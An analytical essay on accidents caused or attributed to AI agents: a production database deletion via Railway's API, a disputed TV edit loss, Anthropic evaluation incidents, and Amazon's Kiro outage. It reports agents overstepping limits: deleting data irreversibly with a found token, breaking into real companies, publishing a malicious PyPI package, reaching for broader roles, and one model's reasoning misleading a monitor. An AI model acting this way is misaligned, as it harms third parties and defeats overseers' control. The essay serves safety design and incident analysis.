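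The agent's "confession" is weaker evidence than Crane suggests. Asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That may be true, but a model writes such an explanation after the action, and it isn't a record of what caused it. The rule the agent said it had broken was about destructive git commands. The agent deleted the volume with a web request, which a filter built from the rule's wording would not have blocked.

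The user didn't know how powerful the token was and left it where the agent could find it, and the model used it on a guess. Neither mistake would have mattered much if the deletion had been reversible. Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the same deletion through the API took effect at once.

Railway had received a warning eleven days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) wrote on the company's forum that they had deleted the wrong volume with the same API command and lost a live database. An employee replied that the manual described the deletion as permanent and that the 48 hours applied only to the website. The forum's software later marked the question as solved. The post doesn't mention an agent, so a person had apparently already lost data because of this default.

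After the PocketOS accident, Railway gave deletions through the API the same 48 hours. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) puts the reason simply: "One curl shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database". (Curl is a program that sends a single web request.)

Crane had instead asked for a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. This would have stopped the deletion before it took the rental companies offline. But programs that delete old test databases every night would also have to wait for someone to answer, and people who get many such messages may start to approve them by reflex. The delay lets the nightly programs run as before.

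The delay has also caused confusion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon saw deleted volumes still listed, concluded that the deletion had failed and kept repeating it. A label giving the date of final removal would probably have prevented this. The two-day delay may also be too short. A volume deleted on a Friday afternoon, as this one was, disappears for good on Sunday afternoon. Somebody will notice a missing live database before then, but perhaps not a missing archive.

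### The deleted television series

In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, after the finished edit disappeared from a server about a month before the premiere. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reports that unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company had given an AI agent access to the server and the agent had deleted the whole project. TV4 confirmed only a technical breakdown and said it knew nothing about an agent.

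Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4 then investigated and concluded that a person had deleted the series and that no AI was involved. The programme director added that a backup had failed. Tom's Hardware put the claim about an agent in its headline, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, and gave TV4's conclusion only in the text below.

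TV4's finding deserves more weight than the first report, because it followed an investigation and the report's sources are anonymous. But a broadcaster has reasons to prefer a dull explanation, and outsiders can't check either account without a published log. The present evidence is too weak to count this as an AI accident.

Whoever or whatever deleted the edit, a working copy that the same account couldn't delete would have saved it. The raw footage survived, but the editing was lost, and the series will now appear in 2027. The broadcaster evidently had a backup arrangement, but it failed when it was needed, which is why the test procedure includes restoring the data.

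### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

A test can also cause an accident. To measure how well its models can break into computers, Anthropic hides a piece of text on a practice machine and asks the model to retrieve it. It told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the incidents that followed when a misunderstanding with Irregular, the partner that built the exercises, left internet access open.

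Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company, found a real one with the same name, and broke into it. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's systems. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's stolen credentials to go further. Anthropic later found a fourth break-in, which an early version of Opus 4.6 had carried out in January 2026.

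The users here were the testers, who mistakenly relied on a boundary that nobody had checked. A practice machine should start with its network closed. Before each run, a small program inside the machine can try to reach an outside address and cancel the run if it succeeds. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Telling the models that they had no internet access did not close the network, and may have made matters worse by giving them a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

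Anthropic took longer to establish what the models did wrong. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, largely because Claude had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have relied on the models' statements about what they believed.

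The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its run and gave it stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model admitted more often that it might do harm, but it usually continued, stopping only when the evidence left no doubt. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and partly to recklessness. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

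Some tests need network access, so closing the network isn't always possible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions. A test like that needs a list of permitted sites, enforced outside the model.

Anthropic also checked which of its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. Auto mode's classifier would have blocked two. A monitor that read the models' reasoning missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's argument that everything was simulated convinced the monitor as well. This failure supports the decision to withhold the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier.

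None of Anthropic's tests before release had combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. The company has since added such a test, which is probably the most useful response to an accident.

### "User error" as a verdict

In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud service failed after engineers let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, make changes. According to the Financial Times, as reported by The Standard, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours. Amazon disputes this account. It says the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions and was caused by "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

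Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to Amazon statements quoted in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Amazon has a point when it adds that the misconfigured role could have caused the same trouble with any other tool, or by hand. The April deletion that antjanlaban reported to Railway shows that people do make such mistakes by hand.

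The verdict wrongly suggests that the inquiry is over. If the engineer's permissions were broader than anyone expected, some person or process had granted them, and nobody had noticed. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes an insider who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". If an agent can inherit all of an engineer's permissions, its starting permissions are also a default.

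Amazon seems to have accepted some of this in practice. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the tools had an operator's permissions and did not need a second person's approval, and that the company made such reviews mandatory only after the incident. This change to the design protects the next engineer who has too much access.

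Customers judge each other the same way. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a forum thread started by sungkhum, one person wrote that anyone who doesn't leave a key "in a random file like this guy did" should be fine. The advice is sound, but it wouldn't have helped the customer who deleted the wrong volume by hand.

A verdict of "AI error" can end an inquiry just as early. If PocketOS had only switched to another model, the token would still have been there and deletion would still have been immediate. A reviewer can judge any verdict by asking whether the same mistake, made by someone else next week, would do the same damage. If it would, the report should name the default that has to change, whoever was at fault.

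### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports alone can't show how often accidents happen, because they don't include the total number of sessions. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did harm without any attacker. If those cases came from a million sessions, about one session in 5,300 went wrong. If they came from a billion, it was about one in 5.3 million. Cyera sells security products for AI, and readers who see only the count may assume the rate is as high as they already feared.

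The share of accidents that involve AI is also hard to determine. The two Railway customers lost live databases through the same command, within two weeks of each other. One customer's agent ran the command, and the loss made news around the world. The other customer apparently ran it by hand and got a single reply on a forum. The television series became an international story because of the claim about an agent. Anyone who learns about accidents mainly from the news will therefore think that agents cause a larger share of them than they do.

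Early reports also tend to stay in use after they have been corrected. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is an entry in a public incident monitor, dated three days after the accident, with an AI-generated summary. It describes the deletion of all backups and significant data loss. Someone who counts incidents from such entries would miss that Railway later recovered the data.

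Other accidents go unreported because the victims don't notice them. When Anthropic contacted two of the companies its models had broken into, neither had detected the intrusion. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching 141,006 test runs, six of which had done harm, or about one in 23,500. A designer needs the rate among runs with an open connection, which is presumably higher because many of the runs searched may not have had one.

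Near misses are also absent from the record unless a company logs them. Anthropic has described three actions that auto mode blocked on the company's own systems. In one, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead. In another, it was about to shut down hundreds of processors in the middle of training runs. In the third, someone had asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the account. All three could have become accidents like the ones above. But a log of blocked actions also includes false alarms. About 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block, and someone would have to read a sample to tell how many of those blocks prevented harm.

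People also don't file reports when a default works. A customer who deletes the wrong volume and restores it through the link in Railway's email has no reason to tell anyone. But Railway could count the clicks on that link. Each click that follows a mistaken deletion through the API represents a volume that would have been lost immediately under the old default.
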